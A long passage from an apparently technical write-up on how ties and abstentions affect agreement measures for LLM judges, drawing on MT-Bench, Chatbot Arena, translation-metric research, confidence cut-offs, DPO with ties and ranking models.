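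Exact agreement is a weighted average of agreement on the pairs that stay and agreement on the pairs that go. If c is coverage, d is directional agreement, and t is the share of the dropped pairs on which both sides recorded a tie, then

exact agreement = c × d + (1 − c) × t.

In the example, at least one side recorded a tie on 56 pairs, and both did on 8, so t is 14.3%. The formula gives 0.72 × 83.3% + 0.28 × 14.3% = 64%.

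Dropping ties therefore raises agreement whenever d is larger than t, which is the usual case. It lowers agreement when t is larger than d, that is, when the two sides agree about ties more reliably than about winners. If both had recorded a tie on 50 of the 56 pairs, exact agreement would be 170/200, or 85%, and dropping the ties would lower it to 83.3%.

This can happen when many of the responses are identical or nearly so. It can also happen when both judges declare many ties, and *LLMAdBench* warns that raw agreement is then misleading. Two judges that each declared a tie on a random 90% of pairs would agree on more than 81% of them without reading any responses. In this case exact agreement is the inflated measure, and kappa would be near zero.

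### What if the judge had been forced to choose?

The table can't show whether the judge would have found the better response in the dropped pairs if it had been made to choose, but the table does limit the possibilities.

The person made a choice on 180 pairs. The judge chose on 144 of these and declared a tie on the other 36. If the judge had to choose on those 36 as well, and its other choices stayed the same, its agreement with the person would be between 66.7% (120/180), if none of the new choices matched the person's, and 86.7% (156/180), if all of them did. The range is 20 points wide because the judge declared a tie on 20% of the pairs.

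Directional agreement, at 83.3%, is close to the upper bound. It is the right estimate only if the judge would have matched the person on 30 of the 36 ties, the same rate as on the pairs it decided. If the judge had guessed at random on the ties, it would be expected to match on 18 of them, for a total of 76.7%. Giving half credit for each tie produces the same figure, so it amounts to assuming that the judge would guess.

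When a tie is recorded because the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, guessing is the more realistic assumption, since such verdicts did no better than chance in the test by Shaik and colleagues. Ties the judge declares itself may be different, because a judge that detects a slight advantage but still declares a tie could beat chance if forced to choose. An auditor can test this by rerunning those pairs without the tie option.

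### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues reported agreement with and without ties, and the number of votes behind each figure. Their judges date from 2023 and are long out of use, but readers can still use the vote counts to see exactly how dropping ties changed measured agreement.

The study used human votes from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. For MT-Bench, six models answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes the site collected in its first month. Verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped counted as ties.

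On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were dropped, which left 859 of 1,343 votes (64%). When ties were counted as a third label, agreement across all the votes was 66%. Agreement between people fell similarly, from 81% of 479 comparisons to 63% of 721. Under both rules, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another, so the finding that the two rates are similar doesn't depend on how ties were handled. Part of the drop is due to chance, since random guessing scores 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

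The comparison between judges is much more sensitive. These are the judges' agreement rates with the Arena voters:

| Judge | Exact agreement | Votes | Directional agreement | Votes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing two answers | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 | 63% |
| GPT-4, scoring each answer alone | 60% | 2,968 | 85% | 1,761 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 | 51% |
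| Claude-v1 | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 | 48% |

Dropping ties cuts GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 from 11 points to 3. It also reverses the order of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, though the two are too close for this to mean much.

The formula from the invented example shows where the 11 points come from. For all four judges, t is about 0.25, meaning that judge and voter both recorded a tie on about a quarter of the dropped votes. The judges also agreed with voters at similar rates when both made a choice. They differed mostly in how often they chose. With GPT-4's coverage and its own accuracy, Claude-v1 would have had an exact agreement of about 62% instead of 53%.

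Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude that GPT-4 gives a definite answer more often and has less position bias, and that the other judges also do well when they commit. This is a fair conclusion, though how often a judge commits matters a great deal to anyone who needs a label for every pair. GPT-4 chose the voter's preferred answer on about 55% of all votes, and Claude-v1 on about 40%. In the directional figures, 87% and 84%, the gap is only 3 points. Each figure excludes that judge's own ties, so the two come from different sets of votes, and even the 3-point gap is not a strict like-for-like comparison.

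### The pairs that disappear are mostly hard ones

If ties fell on pairs at random, dropping them would only make the sample smaller. In practice they are concentrated on close pairs.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs against LLaMA-13B, by far the weakest of the three, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 67.5% against Claude-v1. Dropping inconsistent verdicts would remove about 1% of the pairs in the most lopsided comparison and about a third in the closest one.

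The judge also does worst on the close pairs that remain. Among votes without ties, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Directional agreement therefore gives the most weight to comparisons that almost any judge would get right. Developers usually want to compare a new model with a slightly older version of itself, so the 70% is a better guide for them than the 85%.

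Dropping ties can also change the mix of subjects. In the same study, verdicts stayed the same after the swap on 86% of maths and coding pairs, but on only 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. If an audit started with equal numbers from the study's eight categories and kept only the consistent verdicts, maths and coding would go from a quarter of the pairs to a third, and the humanities from 12.5% to 7%. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Zheng and colleagues note that judges are more confident on maths and coding even though they are often wrong there.

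An audit can also lose its hard pairs before the outside model judges any pairs, as when the filter removed ties from ShopRank-Bench.

### Three treatments of abstention

An auditor must decide what to do with abstentions as well as ties, even though a judge that abstains has not called the responses equal. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to treat these pairs and argue that each measures something different about the judge.

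In one example, a judge checks whether a text meets a criterion. The judge and a person can each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess".

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The auditor excludes the 30 items on which the judge or the person abstained. Agreement on the other 70 is 50/70, or 0.714. This estimates how often the two agree when neither abstains.

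If the auditor recodes every "cannot assess" as "unmet" and keeps all 100 items, agreement is 0.700. This measures whether the judge and the person agree on whether the criterion was clearly met. Of the 70 matches, 20 involve at least one abstention, so the judge gets credit for saying "unmet" when the person couldn't tell.

If the auditor keeps "cannot assess" as a third label, agreement falls to 0.600. This figure estimates how well the judge reproduces the person's answers, including abstentions. It counts all mismatches equally unless the auditor weights them differently, though confusing "met" with "unmet" is arguably worse than confusing "met" with "cannot assess".

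Kappa falls in the same order, from 0.42 to 0.39 to 0.37.

Recoding is less natural for preference pairs, because neither response is the "negative" one. It makes sense for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new system beat the old one. Suppose A is always the new system in the table of 200 pairs, and a tie counts as "no". The person and the judge both answer yes on 60 pairs and both answer no on 92, which gives 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. This recoding would suit a developer who will replace the old system only if the new one is clearly better.

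*LLMAdBench* keeps ties as a class, on the grounds that indifference is a meaningful answer when two responses differ only in where an advertisement appears. The best of its eight frontier judges matched 50.3% of the human labels. Much of the gap between this and the 85% from MT-Bench may come from how ties were treated and how similar the responses were. With ties included, the MT-Bench figure is 66%.

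Excluding ties and abstentions is the most tempting treatment because it gives the highest agreement figure and needs no further decisions, but that figure is hard to generalise to all items. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine that every abstention hides a verdict that the judge or the person would have given if forced to choose. Agreement on the remaining items equals agreement on all items only if these hidden verdicts would have matched at the same rate. This holds if abstention is unrelated to difficulty. If abstention depends only on something the auditor has recorded, such as the topic, the auditor can still estimate overall agreement by calculating it for each topic and weighting the topics by their original shares.

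Developers let a judge abstain so that it can decline hard cases. The more consistently it abstains on hard pairs, the less we can infer from its agreement on the remaining pairs about the ones it declined. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage next to any agreement figure that excludes abstentions. They also recommend tracking the abstention rate, since a change in it is often the first sign that a prompt has become unstable or that the data have changed.

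### Abstentions that cluster on one topic

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* gives a clear example of abstention that is far from random. Its labelling method starts with a language model that reads each prompt and records features such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. In a test on 200 prompts that six people had annotated, the model returned usable output for 192, a failure rate of only 4%.

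All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm. In each, the model refused or encouraged the user to seek help instead of classifying the prompt. The failure rate was 36% in this group and zero everywhere else, including on 19 self-harm prompts that only looked dangerous.

Dropping the failures raises the overall score only slightly. The model identified the topic correctly on 147 of 187 prompts (78.6%) if the failures are left out, and on 147 of 195 (75.4%) if they count as errors. (Another five prompts had no agreed topic because the human votes were tied.) But dropping the failures matters a great deal for a safety audit, because it removes more than a third of the prompts on which a bad label could do the most harm. The task here was to classify single prompts, but a judge that reads two responses to such a prompt could fail in the same way.

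Ties had less effect on the preference labels that hand-written rules built from these features. The judge matched 350 of these labels, reversed 93 and recorded only 22 ties, so how the ties are counted makes little difference. Agreement is 79.0% without the ties and 75.3% if they count as mismatches. If the judge had been forced to choose on all 22, agreement could have been at most 80.0%.

The low number of ties is partly due to how the pairs were selected. The researchers kept only prompts for which the rules and the judge could each produce at least one preference. They later removed 16 more pairs on which the rules gave a tie or no verdict. Ties would probably be more common in a fresh sample of responses.

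Even a few missing labels can change which of two models looks better. The researchers had two other language models read the prompts and then applied the same rules again:

| Model reading the prompts | Label kept | Label reversed | No label | Agreement, missing labels dropped | Agreement, missing labels as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 409 | 46 | 10 | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 396 | 40 | 29 | 90.8% | 85.2% |

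Mistral-Large is ahead by 0.9 points if the auditor drops the missing labels, but GLM-4.5-Air is ahead by 2.8 points if they count as errors. This suggests that the two models reverse labels about equally often, and that Mistral-Large more often leads to no label. Readers need the three counts to see this clearly, because neither percentage shows it alone.

### Finding ties that a paper doesn't mention

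When a paper reports both exact and directional agreement, a reader can work out roughly how many ties there were. Coverage, the share of pairs kept, is at most exact agreement divided by directional agreement, because the matches among the kept pairs can't exceed the total number of matches.

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) presents a system that writes supportive replies to people who describe emotional struggles on Reddit. Three language models judged its replies against those of other systems, and the researchers checked how well the judges agreed. For gpt-4o-mini and deepseek-v4-flash, exact agreement was 0.66 and directional agreement, which leaves out ties, was 0.82. Both judges therefore picked a winner in at most 0.66/0.82, or about 80%, of the comparisons, so at least one of them recorded a tie in about a fifth or more.

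This is surprising because the judges almost never declared ties, which made up at most 0.4% of the verdicts in any comparison in the main results. The likely explanation is that each judge assessed every pair six times, three times in each order, and that the agreement analysis combined the six verdicts into one. If a judge always picked the first reply, its verdicts would split three to three and the analysis would record a tie.

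If so, most of these ties reflect position bias or unstable judgment, and very few are cases where a judge considered the replies equally good. The directional figure of 0.82 excludes all of them. It measures how often two judges agree once each has reached a stable preference, but not how often they reach one.

Agreement with ties and agreement without them can also support different conclusions about the same judge. Han and colleagues compared gpt-4o-mini's agreement with psychology experts to the agreement between people on MT-Bench, which was 0.63 with ties and 0.81 without. The judge scored 0.64 with ties, about the same as people, but 0.74 without, which is clearly lower. The exact figures are hard to compare across the two studies because the ties arose differently. On MT-Bench, people pressed a tie button. Han and colleagues averaged each expert's ratings on four five-point scales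 and recorded a tie only when two averages were exactly equal. When they used the experts' overall rankings instead, the same judge's agreement fell to 0.57 with ties and 0.66 without.

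## Which rule for ties fits which use of the judge?

A developer who filters training data can discard ties with little harm, but someone who ranks chatbots by public votes would lose about a third of the data by doing so. Machine translation researchers have long struggled with how to handle ties, because they compare automatic scores with human scores on huge numbers of translation pairs, many of them tied. Their main annual workshop changed its rule for ties four times between 2010 and 2022.

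### Five kinds of pair

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examine how well automatic metrics match scores from expert translators. A language model that gives each response a score is a metric in this sense. Take two translations of the same sentence. The pair is concordant if the experts and the metric prefer the same one, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. Otherwise there is a tie, in the human scores only, in the metric's scores only, or in both. Write C, D, Tₕ, Tₘ and Tₕₘ for the five counts. Then

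τ_b = (C − D)/√((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ))

τ₁₀ = (C − D − Tₘ)/(C + D + Tₘ)

τ₁₃ = (C − D)/(C + D)

acc_eq = (C + Tₕₘ)/(C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ).

The first three are variants of Kendall's tau, and acc_eq, the replacement that Deutsch and colleagues propose, is exact agreement. τ₁₃ is directional agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1. τ₁₀ applies the same rescaling to the rule that drops human ties and counts the judge's ties as errors, and a further variant, τ₁₄, applies it to the rule that gives the judge's ties half credit. Each of the four treatments of the 200-pair table therefore matches one of these measures.

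Deutsch and colleagues compare the measures on six translations. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the other gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The six translations make 15 pairs.

| Metric | C | D | Tₕ | Tₘ | Tₕₘ | τ_b | τ₁₀, τ₁₃ and τ₁₄ | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

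The second metric ranks one item above the other in all six pairs that the experts tied, yet three tau variants give it a perfect score. Only acc_eq scores the first metric clearly higher.

Whether a rule should penalise a metric for picking a winner when humans tied depends on what the human tie means. In the English–German data, the experts tied 53% of pairs, and in most of those they had found no errors in either translation. A metric that picks a winner in those pairs is probably reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If the ties came from labellers who couldn't decide, there would be less reason to penalise the metric for choosing.

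### How coarser scores raised the correlation

The workshop often calculates tau separately for each source sentence, over about 15 translations, and averages the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ_b is 0/0, and the evaluators leave that sentence out of the average.

Deutsch and colleagues showed how to exploit this with Metric-X, a metric with finely graded scores. They rounded its scores into a small number of equal-width buckets, so translations of similar quality got the same score. Sentences with hard comparisons then dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a large margin, even though the rounding had only removed information.

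The problem also affected a real comparison. A coarse metric called MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270 on τ_b, but its average covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

τ₁₀ errs in the other direction, because a tie can only lower it. GPT-4, prompted to score translations, tied about 70% of the English–German pairs. It came first of 18 metrics by τ_b and fifteenth by τ₁₀. Breaking ties at random would raise the τ₁₀ of a similar GPT-3.5 judge from −0.34 to about 0.15, and a measure that rewards coin flips is a poor guide to which judge to use.

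### Tie calibration

acc_eq has a bias of its own. A metric with many decimal places almost never produces a tie, so it misses nearly all the human ones. Metric-X scored only 0.325 on the English–German pairs, while a dummy metric that ties every pair scored 0.534.

Deutsch and colleagues correct this with tie calibration:

1. Calculate the gap between the metric's two scores for every pair.
2. Go through these gaps from smallest to largest, using each as a candidate threshold ε.
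3. Count every pair with a gap of at most ε as a tie, and recalculate acc_eq.
4. Keep the ε that gives the highest acc_eq.

In the six-item example, the second metric starts with 9 correct pairs out of 15. A threshold of 1 turns five pairs into ties. The experts had tied three of them, so the metric gains three pairs and loses two, for a total of 10. A threshold of 2 also gives 10, and larger ones give 9, 7 and 6. Calibration therefore raises acc_eq from 0.60 to 0.67, still far below the other metric's 0.93.

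On the real data, calibration raised Metric-X's score from 0.325 to 0.605, the best result. That is only 7 points above the dummy's score, but readers can't know this unless the paper also reports the dummy's score.

A threshold doesn't always transfer to new data. For another metric, BLEURT-20, Deutsch and colleagues compared thresholds fitted on the workshop's 2021 and 2022 data. For English–German, the two thresholds differed by 0.03, and swapping them changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, neither year's threshold transferred to the other year's data, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

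Deutsch and colleagues still fit the threshold on the test data, arguing that this treats all metrics alike. That is reasonable for ranking metrics against each other. But an auditor usually wants to know how a judge will do on unlabelled pairs, and a threshold tuned to the test pairs partly fits chance features of those pairs. The auditor should therefore fit the threshold on one set of prompts and measure agreement on another.

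Fitting the threshold on small groups makes this worse. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024), people gave every answer on one task the lowest score. A threshold fitted to that task alone could be as wide as the whole scale, which would tie every pair and give perfect agreement. The paper instead fitted one threshold per metric across all tasks.

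### Which ties are right, and what is a tie worth?

A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a judge is good at finding winners but bad at finding ties. Tie precision and tie recall measure performance on ties separately. Tie precision, Tₕₘ/(Tₕₘ + Tₘ), is the share of the judge's ties that people also tied, excluding pairs with no human label. Tie recall, Tₕₘ/(Tₕₘ + Tₕ), is the share of human ties that the judge found. In the 200-pair table, precision is 8/44, or 18%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%.

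A judge's recall on ties means little without its precision. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14–18% of nearly 14,000 pairs of arguments ties, depending on which quality they were judging. Mistral-7B, a small model, called as many as 92% of the pairs ties under one prompt. At that rate, it would find most of the human ties, but at least four in five of its ties would be wrong.

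Some test sets have no human ties because every pair has a known winner. Evaluators then often give the judge half credit for a tie. This rewards guessing, because a judge that is more than 50% sure of one answer scores higher on average by choosing it than by calling a tie. If the judge is 60% sure that A is better, for example, choosing A earns 0.6 points on average and a tie earns 0.5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also reports squared error, which treats ties differently. A tie has an error of 0.25, and a choice made with confidence q has an average error of 1 − q. To minimize the expected error, a judge that can only answer "A", "B" or "tie" should answer "tie" unless its confidence in A or B is above 75%.

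Wang and colleagues also found that many tied pairs still contain a usable preference. Their judges scored each response from 1 to 9. When only the most probable score counted, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, picked the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. Half credit is too low for such ties, but it is fair for verdicts that change with the order of the responses, since those did no better than chance in the test by Shaik and colleagues.

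The choice of rule matters most to someone who wants the best of several answers. If two answers share the top score, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, can usually break the tie, provided the judge's developer gives access to those probabilities. Tie calibration, which treats scores within a threshold of each other as tied, would do harm here. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1, the second answer ties with both the first and the third, but the third still beats the first.

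### Accepting only the confident verdicts

A judge that reports its confidence lets the user choose how many verdicts to accept. The user ranks the pairs by confidence and plots agreement against coverage as the confidence cut-off falls. With this coverage–accuracy curve, the user can compare two judges at the same coverage, which their separate directional figures don't allow.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give points on such a curve for Llama-3.1-70B, judging MT-Bench pairs on which people had a preference.

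| Highest error rate allowed | Share of pairs judged |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 15% | 79% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 5% | 7% |

Cutting the error from 20% to 10% means dropping about two-fifths of the pairs, and cutting it to 5% means dropping nearly all the rest. The judge is an older model, and a better one should require dropping fewer pairs for the same reduction in error.

The confidence measure averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. If the judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%. This correctly reflects the judge's uncertainty, even though each verdict looks confident alone.

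A cut-off may look good on a sample partly by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a safety margin to allow for this. The user sets α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement between the judge and people on accepted pairs, and δ, a small allowed probability that the true rate exceeds α. People label a calibration set, typically 500 pairs. The procedure starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the judge's disagreements with people on the accepted pairs and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true rate. It keeps the last cut-off before that limit exceeds α.

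For example, with α = 15% and δ = 10%, a cut-off that accepts 100 calibration pairs passes only if the judge disagreed on 10 or fewer, so the observed agreement must be at least 90% to guarantee 85% agreement.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge matches people | confidence ≥ cut-off) ≥ 1 − α.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes with a chain of three models, where each model passed its low-confidence pairs to a stronger one. With a target of 85%, the chain judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, using the loosest cut-off that met the target on the calibration set, with no margin, met it in only 54% of splits.

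The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same distribution. It held in one test where the new answers came from different models than the calibration answers, but a change of topic or language could be a harder test. The guarantee is also for average agreement across all accepted pairs, so agreement on one topic can be much lower.

The promised agreement also applies only to pairs on which people have a preference, because the Arena labels in this test had no ties and Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data. But in use, a judge will be given some pairs that people would call ties, and nobody can remove those in advance.

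"Guaranteed" can also have weaker meanings. The bound in *SCOPE* holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may yield a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the bound. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an abstention as no loss and limits the average loss over all pairs, so a judge that accepts 20% of pairs and gets half of them wrong has an average loss of 10%. None of these guarantees carries over directly to picking the best of several answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that existing methods cover only pairs, and proposes narrowing down the candidates before the judge picks one.

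### Ties in training data

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response, so it has no natural way to use a tie. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether discarding such pairs was wise. They had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one labelled as chosen.

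Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, and a similar experiment on summaries had the same result. The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to its starting point. This makes sense because, if neither response is better, the ideal model leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

The researchers then changed the training loss to use an explicit tie label. Training now pushed the scores of the two responses apart for clear pairs and together for tied ones, and adding ties no longer did harm. Dropping ties is therefore a sound rule for ordinary DPO, but not the only option. Dropping them also changes which prompts the data covers. If a judge abstains mostly on self-harm prompts, as one did in an earlier example, those prompts are lost from training.

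### Ties in rankings

Suppose a new model wins on 8 prompts, loses on 2 and ties on 90. Dropping the ties gives it a win rate of 80%, while counting each tie as half a win gives it 53%. The new model is ahead under both rules, but its lead on the Elo scale used in chess is about 240 points under the first and about 20 under the second.

Most rankings of language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength πᵢ and sets

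P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

It leaves no room for ties, so Chatbot Arena has counted each as half a win and half a loss. Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. The Rao–Kupper model (1967) assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)πᵢπⱼ/((πᵢ + νπⱼ)(νπᵢ + πⱼ)).

The Davidson model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

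P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

In both, ν controls how common ties are. Setting ν to 2 in the first and 1 in the second makes equal systems tie a third of the time. If A is then four times as strong as B, the models predict:

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | 20% | none | 80% |
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 11% | 22% | 86% |
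| Davidson | 57% | 14% | 29% | 80% |

In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins stays at 4:1 however common ties are. In the Rao–Kupper model, a higher threshold also makes the stronger system's lead among decisive votes look larger.

Choosing between Davidson's model and the half-win rule often makes little difference to the order of the systems. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every system meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them as if a win earned two points and a tie one, which is the same order the half-win rule gives.

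Evidence on which model fits better is mixed. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that both extensions missed the tie counts in Chatbot Arena by more than 10%, because a single ν can't describe every pair of chatbots. Letting ν vary between pairs cut the error about a hundredfold. Davidson's model unexpectedly fitted worse than simple rules such as the half-win in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022).

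In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption, shared by all these methods, that a tie is evidence that two systems are close. They replayed about 160,000 votes from three chatbot arenas, 30–40% of them ties, and predicted each result from the ratings so far. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to cover ties. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not help.

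Draws depended more on the prompt than on the gap between the two models' ratings. They were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The rating gap made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the most unequal tenth of pairings.

The gains are small. Accuracy for Bradley–Terry ratings of search systems rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, which is enough to doubt that a draw should pull two ratings together, but not to show that draws are worthless. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Zheng and colleagues, whose GPT-4 judge was far less consistent on close pairs, because their ties came from the judge's position bias, while these draws are people's votes.

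A tie can also mean that both answers are bad, and Chatbot Arena has a separate button for this. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed level. The stronger model's share of decisive votes also stayed level in 2024. Anyone who counted both buttons as ties would see ties become more common and might conclude that the models were converging, when the voters had only become harder to please.

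### Matching the rule to the use

| Use of the judge | Rule for ties | What to report beside the result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing labels | Keep ties as a third label and use exact agreement (acc_eq). If the judge gives scores, fit the tie threshold on separate pairs. | All the counts, tie precision and recall, the threshold, and the score of a dummy that always ties |
| Filtering training pairs | Drop ties for ordinary DPO, or use a loss that accepts them. Set the confidence cut-off on human labels. | Coverage overall and by topic, the guaranteed agreement, and where the calibration pairs came from |
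| Picking the best answer | Break ties with a finer score, such as the average over the judge's probabilities. Choose at random only if that also ties. | How often the top answers tie, how often the tie-break is right, and how much of the possible gain the choice recovers |
| Ranking models | Count ties as half wins or use Davidson's model, then check whether the order survives without them. | Wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, with "both are bad" counted separately |

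## What does agreement between two models say about agreement with people?

We can learn very little about agreement with people from agreement between two models alone. If a set of labels and an outside judge agree on 95% of pairs, they must match people's preferences about equally often, but that rate could be 90% or 50%, and finding out which requires asking people.

### What the agreement rate settles

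Suppose a person has also judged each pair, and every judgment picks one of the two responses, with no ties. If the label L and the judge J agree on a pair, either both match the person or neither does. If they disagree, exactly one of them matches.

Let a be the rate at which L and J agree. One can do better than the other only on the pairs where they disagree, so their rates of agreement with people differ by at most 1 − a. If L and J agree on 95% of pairs, the difference is at most 5 percentage points.

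The level of both accuracies depends on b, the share of pairs on which both miss. L and J both match the person on a − b of the pairs, and one of them matches on a further 1 − a. Their two accuracies therefore add up to 2(a − b) + (1 − a), and the average is

(1 + a)/2 − b.

Comparing L with J can't reveal b, because a pair that both got right looks exactly like a pair that both got wrong. Here are two ways in which 1,000 pairs could give 95% agreement:

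| | Both near 90% | Both near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the person | 875 | 475 |
| Only L matches | 25 | 25 |
| Only J matches | 25 | 25 |
| Both miss | 75 | 475 |
| Accuracy of L | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of J | 90% | 50% |

The auditor sees 950 matches and 50 mismatches in either case. In the right-hand column, L and J predict people's choices no better than a coin toss, though they may share a strong bias, such as favoring longer answers.

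Since b can be anything from 0 to a, the average accuracy at 95% agreement could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. The upper limit is more useful. If L and J agreed on only 70% of pairs, their average accuracy could be at most 85%, so at least one of them would miss people's preferences on 15% of pairs or more. Low agreement therefore proves that at least one model often misses people's preferences. High agreement, such as Claude's 43 matches on 45 pairs from ShopRank-Bench, doesn't prove that people would make the same choices.

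With ties as a third label, L and J can disagree and both be wrong. Their accuracies still differ by at most 1 − a, but their average accuracy can be lower than the formula gives.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a real case close to the right-hand column. In tests at Squoosh, a company that sells predictions about web pages, language models compared two versions of a page and predicted which had won an experiment with real visitors. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but each agreed with the actual results at only about 0.2. Nearly half of the recorded winners came from experiments without a statistically significant difference, which could have hidden some skill. But on the significant results alone, the main judge's kappa was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. Fifteen human experts did no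 better, predicting the results at about chance even though they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53.

### Adding a human check of the judge

Suppose a separate study found that J matches people on 85% of the same pairs. L differs from J on 5% of pairs. If J was right on all of those, L's accuracy is 80%, and if J was wrong on all of them, it is 90%. In general, if q is J's accuracy,

q + a − 1 ≤ accuracy of L ≤ 1 − |q − a|.

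The bounds are for readers who have only the two published rates. They assume that both rates describe the same pairs, or random samples from the same pool. Anyone who has the individual human labels can compare L with them directly instead.

It is tempting to replace the range with a single estimate by assuming that L departs from J equally often on the pairs J got right and the pairs J got wrong. L then loses 85% of the 5 points and gains the other 15%, which gives

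aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%.

This independence is the doubtful step, because models tend to disagree on close pairs, and J is more likely to differ from people on those too. If J matched people on only 60% of the pairs where it disagreed with L, then L's accuracy would be 84%. But if a much weaker model had produced L, J might match people in nearly every disagreement, and L's accuracy would be close to 80%.

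Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, use the same correction for a small model that checks whether an answer is right. They trained and scored it on labels from a larger model, Nemotron-Super. They also had 11 people make 3,212 annotations, which matched Nemotron's labels 97.5% of the time. To estimate the small model's accuracy against people, they calculate

A_H = (2ρ − 1)A_S + 1 − ρ,

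where A_S is its accuracy against Nemotron's labels and ρ is the rate at which those labels match people. This is the previous formula rearranged. On SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension test, A_S was 89.3% and ρ was 97.1%, so the estimate is 87.0%. The bounds allow anything from 86.4% to 92.2%.

The paper states the assumption and reports that it fits the data, but its list of mismatches gives some reason for doubt. A third of the 80 cases where Nemotron and the annotators differed were answers that could reasonably be judged either way. The small model probably disagrees with Nemotron more often on such answers too, which would make the estimate too low. But it may also have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes during training, which would make the estimate too high.

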